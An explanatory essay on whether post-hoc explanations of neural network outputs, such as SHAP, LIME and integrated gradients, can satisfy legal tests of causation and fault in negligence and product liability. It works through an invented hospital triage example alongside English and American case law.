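# Can explanations of neural network outputs satisfy legal tests of causation and fault?

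## What must be proved, and what is an explanation?

An explanation of a neural network's output is an account of why the network gave that answer and not another. Courts use legal tests of causation and fault to decide whether one person must pay for another's injury. Explanations become relevant to these tests when a network's output plays a part in an injury and the injured person, the claimant, sues. A court can ask a driver or a surgeon to testify about their reasons but can't ask a network, so computer scientists have built methods that explain outputs after the fact. Lawyers want to know whether those explanations prove anything that a court needs proved.

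The claimant cannot sue the network itself. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, points out that an AI system has no legal personality. The claimant must therefore identify a person or company behind the system and link the injury to what that person or company did.

### The triage example

In an invented case, a hospital uses a neural network to sort arriving patients. The network takes two inputs for each patient. T is 1 if the patient walked in and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the patient is under 40 and 0 if not. The network marks a patient "not urgent" if T=1 or Y=1, so either fact is enough by itself. A patient under 40 walks in, and the network wrongly marks the patient "not urgent". Treatment is delayed, and the patient is injured.

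The developer is the company that built and trained the network. It had left young walk-in patients out of both the training data and the test data. The deployer is the hospital, which used the network.

A real triage network would take in far more than two facts, and nobody would give the parties its rule in one line. The example also deliberately doesn't specify the training data. The developer might have trained the network on thousands of young walk-in patients and still ended up with the same rule.

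### What the claimant has to prove

The usual claim for careless injury is negligence. It has five elements:

- Duty: the law required the defendant to take care towards people in the claimant's position.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell short of reasonable care. This is what "fault" means in a negligence case.
- Factual cause: the harm would not have happened without the breach. Lawyers call this the but-for test, though courts have alternatives for cases that it handles badly.
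- Proximate cause: the harm was closely enough tied to the breach, which usually means that it was foreseeable.
- Damage: the claimant suffered harm of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

Many lawyers count four elements, because they combine the two kinds of cause. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found the four-element version in every American state, with perhaps two exceptions. Some scholars object, as the University of British Columbia's wiki notes, that the single word "cause" combines two different ideas. The longer list, which separates them, is better here because an explanation of a network may well help with one and not the other.

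Explanations seldom matter to the question of duty, but duty determines who can be a defendant. The hospital plainly owes its patients a duty of care. Whether the developer does too varies by country. American courts presume a duty unless a special rule removes it, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, and Lawfare says a company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. In England, the Law Commission considers it unclear which of the firms behind a medical AI system owe the patient a duty.

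Breach depends on whether a person acted as a reasonable and prudent person would have in the same circumstances. A network's mistake does not by itself prove breach, because a careful developer can produce a network that sometimes errs. In the triage example, the claimant would point to the missing patients and argue that a careful developer would have included them or at least tested the network on them.

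Factual cause requires proof that the breach caused the harm, and proof that the network caused it is not enough. The court therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care, not with what would have happened if the hospital had not had the network. If, for instance, the developer should have included young walk-in patients in the training data, somebody must say how a network trained on that data would have marked this patient, and that network does not exist.

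Proximate cause, which English lawyers call legal causation or remoteness, limits liability. VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* gives the example of a person who has a mishap with a paint bucket on a raised platform, after which the owner of the car parked below has a heart attack. The person with the bucket could not reasonably have foreseen the heart attack and probably would not be liable for it. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, treats proximate cause as a normative question about how far responsibility should extend, separate from the factual question of causation. If that is right, an explanation of how a network works could not settle proximate cause alone, but it might show what kind of failure a developer should have foreseen.

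The claimant bears the burden of proof on all of this, but in most civil cases only has to show that each fact is more likely than not to be true. Americans call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and the English call it the balance of probabilities. *Preponderance of Evidence*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, contrasts it with proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which applies in criminal trials and very few civil ones. An uncertain explanation can therefore still be useful, because it only has to make the claimant's version of events more likely than the alternative. An engineer would want much more certainty before saying that a fault was understood.

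Product liability offers a second route. Here the claimant need not prove a breach and proves a defect in the product instead, meaning a condition that makes its maker liable. American courts usually apply it as strict liability, so that the care a manufacturer took does not matter, as Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, set out. They add that for some kinds of defect the inquiry drifts back towards negligence. They also point to a difficulty with software, which has features of a product and of a service, and harm from a service usually sends the claimant back to proving a lack of reasonable care. The European Union has settled that point by treating software as a product in its new Product Liability Directive, according to Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*

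A claimant who does not have to prove breach must still show that the defect caused the harm. Wagner argues that causation matters even more under strict liability because, without a fault requirement, it largely determines who pays.

### From conduct to harm

Put together, these requirements describe a chain. For a claim against the developer in the triage example it looks like this:

| Link | In the triage example | Where the law comes in |
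|---|---|---|
| Human conduct | The developer leaves young walk-in patients out of the training and test data | Breach, if a careful developer would have included them |
| A property of the trained network | The rule "not urgent if T=1 or Y=1" | Defect, in a product liability claim |
| The output | This patient's mark, "not urgent" | No element of its own, but the claim runs through it |
| What people did with the output | Treatment is delayed | Possible breach by the hospital |
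| The harm | The patient's injury | Damage |

Causation connects the rows, and a gap between any two of them can defeat the claim. Suppose an expert proves conclusively that the network's rule produced the mark. The developer can still reply that better data would have led to the same rule, or that the patient would have waited just as long with a different mark because every doctor was busy.

The first row often involves several parties. The Law Commission describes a medical diagnosis system in which a healthcare provider hires a contractor, the contractor takes a general-purpose model from a third company and trains it further, and a specialist firm helps to prepare the data. The provider has immediate control over the tool, since it could stop using it, but perhaps little influence over the design. The data firm has no contact with patients but may have shaped the system more than anyone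 else. A property of the finished network could trace back to any one of these parties or to several of them.

A patient in England may be able to avoid part of this by suing the hospital. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a body chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms, as Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) records. In one of its examples, which is close to the triage case, an NHS Trust buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer and a defect in the tool harms a patient. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, the Trust could not escape liability by blaming the developer, though it could seek a contribution from it afterwards. The Trust and the developer would then argue between themselves about where the defect came from.

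The fourth row raises separate questions of fault, because staff may trust a system so much that they neglect other evidence (automation bias). Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger's *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* notes that a court may want to know what explanations users received before and during operation, as well as what an expert can reconstruct later. A nurse who saw only "not urgent" was in a different position from one who also saw that the mark was based on age and manner of arrival.

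### Why the weights are not reasons

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, of which large networks have billions. The computer turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple fixed step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. It then puts the results through further rounds of the same steps, and the final numbers are the output. A program sets the weights, rather than a person. Developers typically start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and have the program adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times.

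Programmers wrote the rules of older software themselves. If the triage system had been built that way, a lawyer with access to the program could have found the line about walking in and being under 40. A neural network's rule is instead spread across weights that also help process every other patient, and quite different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. A weight of 0.37 does not stand for "under 40" or anything else a witness could put into words. Ordinary training reduces the network's errors, and nothing in it favours weights that people can read. The weights produce the output, but a judge could not learn from reading them why this patient had to wait.

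The Law Commission distinguishes this kind of opacity from secrecy. Its example of secrecy is *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a risk score used in sentencing, whose method was a trade secret. A court can in principle order a company to disclose a secret, but no order can make billions of weights intelligible. The Law Commission notes that even a system's designers may be unable to identify the reasons for an output.

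### Four kinds of explanation

Researchers have mostly tried to fill the gap with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output, rather than explanations that can be read directly from the model. Four kinds of explanation matter for liability. Fresz and colleagues illustrate the first two with a rejected loan application.

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, so that a short time in employment might get the largest share in the rejection.
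- A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the applicant would have got the loan after five years in work.
- A causal model is a set of variables and equations from which one can work out what would happen if some variable were set to another value.
- A model's own stated reasons are the answer that a language model, a network that produces text, gives when someone asks why it produced its output.

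None of these is worth much in court unless it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. Fresz and colleagues, who call this property correctness, report that most current methods do not guarantee it. Checking whether several methods agree helps somewhat but does not guarantee it either. Fresz and colleagues also describe most methods as non-causal, which is a problem when the legal question is about causes. An unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing, and a judge cannot easily tell that it is unfaithful.

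Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as this patient's mark, while a global explanation concerns how the network decides in general. Factual cause concerns one patient on one day, but defect and breach often depend on the wider pattern, because a developer makes choices about data and testing before any particular patient arrives. So even a perfect explanation of a single output could be almost no help in deciding fault. Buiten and colleagues accordingly argue that explanations must correspond to the facts the claimant has to prove, such as fault, defect and causality.

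Lawyers disagree about how much legal proof depends on such explanations. *Causation in Civil Law and the Problems of Transparency in AI*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, calls transparency indispensable for establishing causation in many cases. According to an abstract on The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, many tort scholars think opacity ordinarily makes it infeasible to prove negligence or defect. In *Untangling AI Liability*, whose abstract LexBlog reprints, Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue instead that existing tort principles can resolve many of the difficulties. In many cases the UKJT likewise sees no "practical difficulty in applying the normal principles", as Freshfields quotes it.

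This disagreement is partly about law and partly about what the explanations can do. Most explanations start from the network's output, which is in the middle of the causal chain. The claimant needs to connect that output back to somebody's conduct and forward to an injury. Which of those links can an explanation prove?

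## What does the law mean by a cause?

Courts in England and the United States usually begin with the but-for test. The court replaces the breach with lawful conduct, leaves the rest of the defendant's activity in place, and considers what would have happened. If the claimant would still have suffered the harm, the breach was not a cause of it. When the breach is a failure to act, the question is what would have happened if the defendant had complied with the duty, according to CLIC's *Factual causation*, a Hong Kong legal guide.

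The standard English illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, which Stewarts' *Causation* (2021) summarises. A hospital negligently sent home a man with acute stomach pains, and he died of arsenic poisoning later that day. The evidence was that he would have died even with prompt treatment, so his widow lost. The court compared what happened with what would have happened if the hospital had treated him properly, rather than if there had been no hospital.

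In the claim against the triage developer, the court likewise imagines the same hospital, with the same crowded waiting room and the same decision to use a network, and changes only the training data. The claimant has to show that the resulting network would probably have marked this patient urgent, and that an urgent mark would have led to treatment early enough to prevent the injury.

A different breach calls for a different comparison. If the claimant says that the developer should have tested the network on young walk-in patients, the court asks whether a test would have revealed the error and whether the developer would then have fixed it. If the claimant sues the hospital because no nurse checked the mark, the court leaves the network as it was and imagines a nurse looking at the patient, so the network's inner workings hardly matter to that claim.

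Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations rest on another comparison altogether:

| | But-for test | Explanation of an output |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Somebody's conduct | An input, such as the patient's age |
| What stays the same | The patient and the other circumstances | The network |
| Where the comparison ends | The injury | The output |

The middle row is the main difficulty in a claim against a developer. Better training data would have produced a different network, but an explanation of the output holds the network fixed. An expert can't learn how a properly trained network would have treated the patient by varying the patient's age in the existing one. The last row matters too. *Barnett* was decided entirely on what happened after the mistake, so the widow would still have lost with a perfect account of why the hospital sent her husband home.

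### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test gives odd results when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire that the railway had started merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have done the damage, neither was a but-for cause, and two people who carelessly started such fires could both escape liability. The court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

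American courts came to call this the substantial factor test. It gives the right result for the fires, but nobody has said how large a factor must be to count as substantial. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements that summarise American law, used the phrase in its earlier Restatements of tort law but dropped it from the third because it had proved confusing. The third Restatement instead says that each of multiple sufficient causes counts as a factual cause.

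The legal scholar Richard Wright offered a more exact test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were actually present and were together sufficient for the result. The condition must be necessary for that set to be sufficient, even if the result could have happened without it. The railway's fire, dry weather and a burnable building together make a sufficient set. Without the railway's fire, the rest of the set is not sufficient, so that fire was a cause regardless of the other fire.

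Legal scholars developed the NESS test, and it has no leading case, but courts have considered the problem it addresses. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), the UK Supreme Court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet the court thought it appropriate to call each one a cause.

The triage case has the same structure as the two fires. The network marks a patient "not urgent" if T=1 or Y=1, and this patient had both.

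- But-for: change T to 0 and leave Y at 1, and the mark is still "not urgent". Change Y to 0 and leave T at 1, and again nothing changes. Neither walking in nor being under 40 is a but-for cause of the mark.
- NESS: the rule and T=1 are together sufficient for the mark. Without T=1 the rule alone is not sufficient, so T is a cause. The same reasoning with Y=1 makes Y a cause as well.

The NESS test plainly gives the better answer, because an expert who used only the but-for test would have to report that neither of the two facts the network used caused its output.

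That still doesn't give the claimant a defendant, because T and Y are inputs and neither is anyone's conduct. The patient's being under 40, for example, is not a breach of anyone's duty. The developer's omission may be a but-for cause of the mark, if a network trained on proper data would have marked this patient urgent. So the inputs can fail the but-for test while the breach passes it. Conversely, a single decisive input can pass the test while the omission fails it, if better data would have led to the same rule.

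To be useful in law here, the NESS test has to apply to conduct. Suppose the hospital had also carelessly told its staff to see every walk-in patient last, regardless of the network's output. The patient would still have waited if only the developer's breach had been corrected, because of the hospital's instruction, or if only the hospital's breach had been corrected, because of the mark. Neither breach is a but-for cause of the delay, but both are NESS causes.

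### Contributions and risks

English courts have developed two further doctrines, mostly in cases about industrial disease. Under the doctrine of material contribution to damage, a claimant can succeed by proving that the breach added more than trivially to the harm. In the leading case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel worker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust, only some of which came from the employer's breach. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from the breach had contributed materially to the disease.

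Axon (2022) writes in *A detailed guide to material contribution causation* that the real difficulty lies with injuries that built up from several causes and cannot be divided into parts. Axon describes these cases as hard to recognise but arguably more common in clinical negligence than elsewhere. One such case, *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), has facts close to the triage example. A hospital was slow to diagnose and treat a man's appendicitis while sepsis developed, and his heart and lungs were damaged. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda, held that the negligent part of the delay had materially contributed to the damage. On similar facts, the patient in the triage example would not have to identify the exact hour when the injury became unavoidable.

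The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added this doctrine to the final version of its statement on AI harms. In its example, as Shoosmiths report it, two waste plants, one run by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. Whether this example needs the doctrine depends on the amounts. If the threshold is 10 tonnes and each plant discharges 6, the river would have stayed below the threshold without either one, so both are ordinary but-for causes and the doctrine is not needed. If a third plant also discharges 6 tonnes, any two are enough to cross the threshold, so no plant is necessary or sufficient by itself. The doctrine, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes it, exists for this second situation.

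Lawyers disagree on how far the doctrine reaches. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reads the Taskforce as confining it to cases with several wrongdoers, where the damage would not have occurred without their combined actions. Yet courts applied it in *Bonnington* and *Williams*, which each had only one wrongdoer. The other cause was dust for which the employer was not at fault in *Bonnington*, and the patient's disease in *Williams*. The difference would matter to a patient who sues only the developer.

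The other doctrine, material increase in risk, departs further from the but-for test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. It was medically impossible to show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each claimant to prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

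Courts have applied the *Fairchild* exception narrowly. Clyde & Co (2024) describe the case of Mrs Kerr, a chemistry teacher who had handled asbestos mats and developed a rare abdominal form of mesothelioma. The court refused to apply the exception because her illness had several potential causes, whereas asbestos was the single agent in *Fairchild*. A developer would probably make the same argument about a network's mistake, which might come from missing patients, wrong labels, a badly chosen cut-off or a typing error at the reception desk. Even where the exception applies, each defendant may be liable only for its share of the risk. The House of Lords set that limit in *Barker v Corus* (2006), and Parliament reversed it only for mesothelioma.

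### Bathaee's argument that the tests fail

All these doctrines developed around dust, fires and doctors. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that opaque networks defeat the law's tests of both intent and causation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A network learns from data and spreads what it has learned over thousands of connected units, so even its creators may be unable to say how it reaches a decision or to predict the next one.
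2. Courts decide questions of intent and causation from evidence about people. They hear testimony, read emails and memos, and rely on common experience of why people act as they do.
3. Nobody can cross-examine a network, and its decisions reveal little about what its creators or users intended or expected.
4. If even the creator could not foresee what the network would do, a reasonable person could not have foreseen it either. Proximate cause, which depends on foreseeability, therefore fails.
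5. If nobody can tell which information determined an output, nobody can prove that a particular piece of information mattered. Tests that require such a link fail as well.

Bathaee concludes that people who use opaque AI could escape liability and that some people who rely on it could lose their own claims. To show how a test of intent can fail, he describes a trading program instructed only to maximise profit. It might manipulate the market even though nobody who built or used it meant it to. This is a serious problem for securities law, where many claims require proof of intent. It does not affect the triage example, because a negligence claim does not require intent.

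Bathaee's example for the last premise is an investment fund whose network buys shares in a company that lied about a research project. To win a fraud claim, the fund must show that it relied on the lie. The network may have received data that depended on the project and given it no weight. An expert could change the data and see whether the network would still buy the shares, but only if the fund had kept a copy of the network as it was on the day of the purchase.

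How much of this still applies depends on how opaque the network is, and Bathaee distinguishes two degrees of opacity. With a strong black box, nobody can find out, even by experimenting afterwards, how it decided, which information was decisive or how its inputs rank in importance. Experts can probe a weak black box and get a loose ranking of its inputs, but an input that ranks low overall may be decisive in one person's case and irrelevant in another's. Bathaee describes both categories as idealisations.

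A network is unlikely to be a strong black box in this sense if the parties have a working copy. Anyone can learn the triage network's whole rule by running it four times, once for each combination of T and Y. Real networks have far too many inputs for anyone to try every combination, but an expert can still change one fact about one patient and see whether the output changes. The strong version describes a network that nobody kept, or that its owner will not hand over, better than it describes neural networks in general.

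The fourth premise is also open to attack, since failing to predict a particular decision is different from failing to foresee a kind of harm. But the larger gap for an injured patient is that Bathaee's causation tests don't include the but-for test. They are foreseeability, reliance and standing (the link to the defendant's conduct that a claimant needs to get into an American federal court). The but-for test compares outcomes, and the reasons behind an output are only one possible way to make that comparison. If an expert can show that a network trained on proper data would have marked the patient urgent, the court doesn't need to know why either network answered as it did.

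Bathaee wants courts to keep the tests but apply them on a sliding scale. Where people make the decisions and AI only assists them, the ordinary rules would largely still apply. Where a system acts with little supervision and transparency, liability would be easier to establish, and careless design or monitoring would count more heavily.

### Wagner and the two directions of causation

Wagner is far more hopeful, though he writes about AI mainly as a tool for proving causation, not as the source of the harm. He usefully distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking causation. A court looks backward to decide whether a particular act caused a particular injury, given everything that has since come to light. Forward-looking causation concerns the probability that a type of act will cause a type of harm. Wagner expects computer science to help mostly with the forward-looking kind,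 through causal models that separate causes from mere correlations.

His example of a mere correlation is that crime rises when ice cream sales do. Warm weather increases both, so banning ice cream would not reduce crime. A causal model has arrows from weather to ice cream sales and from weather to crime, which let a researcher work out how changing one variable would affect another. But people must first draw the arrows, and Wagner accepts that they rely on knowledge and guesswork to do so, and that a bad model gives wrong conclusions even when the data are good.

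In the triage example, the forward-looking question is whether leaving young walk-in patients out of the data tends to produce wrong marks for them, and the backward-looking question is whether it produced this patient's wrong mark. A convincing answer to the first question is evidence on the second but does not settle it. Wagner notes that scientists often cannot run the best kind of experiment because they cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison. This obstacle mostly disappears with networks, because an expert can train one on bad data and test it on old records without hurting anyone.

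### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The Taskforce's statement of July 2026 is the most direct reply to the view that opacity defeats causation, at least for English law. It covers unintended harm and treats AI as autonomous technology. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding. It may still carry weight with judges, because few AI cases have reached the courts and, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, courts and lawyers have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

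The Taskforce holds that the but-for test of factual causation applies to AI as it does to anything else. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce accepts that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would have happened otherwise. The Taskforce does not think this difficulty is unique to AI. Its draft statement called the problems "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields, and the final statement keeps that position. The Taskforce deals with the autonomous acts of AI systems separately, largely as a matter of foreseeability.

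The Taskforce separates gaps in the evidence from gaps in the science, and Mandagere sets out the remedies for each. Evidence is missing when someone destroyed it, tampered with it or never collected it. In these cases, English courts can use the principle from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a deafness case in which the employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. If the defendant's own breach made the claimant's case hard to prove, the court judges the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The Taskforce suggests that the principle could apply to a developer who should have made a system record its inputs but did not.

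Experts may also be able to fill such a gap by experiment. Mills & Reeve describe experts reviewing the prompts a user gave an AI system and running different scenarios to test how it arrived at its output. This is a sound way to find out what the network would do with different inputs, but it doesn't test the effect of the developer's choice of training data unless the expert trains another network.

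Sometimes the parties have all the evidence that could exist and still cannot establish what would have happened, because the science is missing. The Taskforce suggests that courts might then turn to *Fairchild* or to material contribution. Suppose an expert trains 100 networks, each starting from different random weights, on data that includes young walk-in patients. If 80 of them mark this patient urgent, the claimant has probably shown that omitting such patients from the original data caused the wrong mark. If only 40 do, the claimant fails the but-for test, even though the omission made a wrong mark more likely. *Fairchild* would help this claimant only if a court were willing to extend it well beyond asbestos.

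Opacity in the ordinary sense, the lack of a readable account of the weights, doesn't fit either category well. Unlike the growth of a mesothelioma, the calculation inside a network is completely known, and anyone with a copy can repeat it. Many cases that look like missing science may instead involve missing records, or experiments that nobody has paid for.

The draft said that the law might well approach factual causation differently where evidence is difficult, but that it remained to be seen whether this would happen for AI. In its response, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers objected that a claimant cannot rely on a possibility. One of its main concerns was that a law firm takes a very large financial risk if nobody knows how the court will treat gaps in the evidence, so injured people, especially vulnerable ones, might not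 find a lawyer at all. The association asked for clearer direction on harm from defective or biased training data and from unpredictable decisions.

The association's fullest example responds to the Taskforce's example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The Taskforce had said that the claimant need only show that the fridge was defective, whether the AI or a faulty capacitor started the fire. The association replied that the manufacturer could use its greater resources to blame the AI chip, whose maker may well be abroad. The owner would have the burnt fridge but probably not the software, and might also have to prove that an extension cord was not responsible.

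Neither body is neutral. The Taskforce's job is to promote English law for new technology, as Fountain Court notes, and the association represents claimants' lawyers. They are also partly addressing different questions, because a legal principle can be adequate even if most people can't afford to rely on it in court. The final statement has more detail than the draft on how courts might deal with causation, but it could not guarantee that they will. Whittaker, who belonged to the Taskforce's expert group, still lists causation in opaque systems among the most difficult challenges.

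## What does feature attribution show?

An expert with a working copy of a network can run it on altered inputs. Feature attribution is a widely used way to summarize the results by assigning each feature of the input a share of the output. The best-known methods, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, all compare the network's output for one patient with its outputs for other inputs, real or artificial. The shares depend heavily on which other inputs are used.

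### How the methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a much simpler formula to the network's behaviour around one case. For a patient's record it works like this:

1. The program makes many copies of the record and alters some of the facts in each.
2. It runs the network on every copy and stores the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real record.
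4. It fits a formula that gives every input a fixed number of points and adds them up. It chooses the points so that the totals match the network's outputs as closely as possible, especially on the copies with large weights.
5. The points are the attribution.

LIME minimises Σ w(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² plus a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that get any points. Here f is the network, g is the simple formula and w represents the weights.

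In the triage example, let 1 stand for "not urgent" and 0 for "urgent". There are only four possible patients, so LIME fits its formula to four records. If all four count equally, walking in and being under 40 get 1/2 each. If each altered fact halves a record's weight, they get 1/3 each. If the record in which both facts differ is left out, they get 0. These results differ only because closeness to the patient is weighted differently; the network is the same. The fit can also be poor. With equal weights, the formula gives this patient a score of 1.25, though the maximum is 1, because a sum of points can't express a rule under which either fact is enough.

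Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, starts from a baseline, meaning a reference patient or group of patients. The program puts this patient's facts in one at a time and records how much the output changes as each one goes in. The order matters, so it averages over every possible order. For d inputs, the share of input j is:

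φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the network's average output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the others come from the baseline. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S go in before j. With 20 inputs there are more than half a million such sets for each input, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

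Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has a certain set of desirable properties. An expert witness could easily overstate this result, because the proof determines how to divide the credit only once v is fixed, and someone still has to choose the baseline that goes into v.

Gradient methods use slopes, which measure how fast the network's score rises when one input rises slightly, so they need a score that varies smoothly. Suppose the triage network computes T + Y − TY, which gives the correct 0 or 1 for all four patients. The slope for T is 1 − Y and the slope for Y is 1 − T. Both are 0 for this patient, so a plain gradient gives neither fact any credit.

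*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the patient:

share of an input = (patient's value − baseline value) × average slope along the line

With a starting point of T=0 and Y=0, the slope for T falls steadily from 1 to 0. Its average is 1/2, so T's attribution is 1/2, and so is Y's.

Between its endpoints, that line passes through fractional values of T and Y that no patient can have, and the shares depend on how the network treats those values. A network that computed T + Y³ − TY³ would give every possible patient the same output as before, so nobody at the hospital could tell the two networks apart. Integrated gradients would still give T a share of 3/4 and Y only 1/4.

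### The baseline is a choice of comparison

SHAP gives the triage patient different shares against different baselines:

| Baseline | Network's output there | Share of T (walked in) | Share of Y (under 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=0, Y=0: an older patient who did not walk in | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T=1, Y=0: an older patient who walked in | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An even mix of the four possible patients | 3/4 on average | 1/8 | 1/8 |

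When the baseline is the older patient who did not walk in, the first fact added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each fact comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. The shares always add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's. When the baseline is the older walk-in patient, that difference is 0, because the network marks both patients "not urgent". In the mixed group, the network marks three of the four patients "not urgent", so the average output is 3/4 and the two facts share a difference of 1/4.

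All three rows are correct, so a developer who wanted to play down the role of age could truthfully report the second, and the claimant could report the first.

The mathematics doesn't determine which row is right, but courts can choose a comparison by asking what would have happened if the defendant had acted lawfully. Sometimes this gives a baseline directly. In a variant of the example, the patient came by ambulance but a receptionist carelessly recorded a walk-in. With proper care, the record would have been T=0, Y=1. Only one input differs from that baseline, so the attribution assigns the whole difference in output to that input. The difference is 0 because being under 40 was enough for the mark, so the receptionist's mistake did not cause the mark. The attribution is correct, but the expert didn't need it, because running the network once on the correct record would have given the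 same answer.

In the claim against the developer, no baseline gives the legal comparison, because a baseline changes the patient and not the network.

### Inputs that go together

Shapley values involve another choice when inputs are correlated. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are under 40 and walk in, while the other half are older and come by ambulance. Suppose also that the network, unlike the one in the triage example, uses only T. The choice is whether age should get any credit for the mark.

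The conditional version of SHAP fills in missing facts from patients who share the known facts. Every patient under 40 in this hospital walks in, so knowing that a patient is under 40 (Y=1) raises the average output from 1/2 to 1. Age therefore gets 1/4, the same as walking in, although the network never uses age. The interventional version fills in missing facts from all patients, whether or not they share the known facts. This breaks the correlation, so age gets 0 and walking in gets 1/2.

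Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the correlation between inputs, because the aim is to find out what the network does with them. They show that the conditional version, which keeps the correlation, can give a large share of the attribution to an input that has no effect on the network's output.

The drawback is that the program must run the network on patients who don't exist, such as a 25-year-old in an ambulance. Nobody has reason to care what the network does with them, so its outputs there may be arbitrary. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) works out an extreme case in which two inputs always have the same value. Two systems can then agree on every real case and still get different SHAP values, because they differ on combinations of values that never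 occur.

Interventional Shapley values are better than conditional ones for testing a claim that a network used a forbidden fact, because the conditional version can attribute an output partly to a fact that the network ignored. Neither version accounts for how the facts influence one another outside the network. Causal versions of Shapley values, such as *cc-Shapley* (2026), try to account for this.

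### Impossibility, disagreement and manipulation

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

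Suppose someone uses the shares to decide between two claims about a network, such as whether a slightly higher blood pressure would raise or lower its score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for moderately rich classes of models, the guaranteed success rates on the two claims can't add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin achieves the same total, with 50% on each. The proof works by keeping the network's behaviour near the patient fixed and altering it further away, which can produce any share for the input in question.

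This is a worst-case result and may not hold for real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested the methods on 20 cases per network. One task was to determine whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it would. The other was to determine whether changing an input made the output vary more than changing 80% of the other inputs did. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

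One of these mistakes appears in a study of cancer trials, where researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. The triage example has too few possible inputs for the theorem to apply, but its attributions also fail to match the results of causal tests. Each fact gets 1/2 against the first baseline, although changing either one alone would not change the mark. Being under 40 gets 0 against the second baseline, although it is a cause of the mark under the NESS test.

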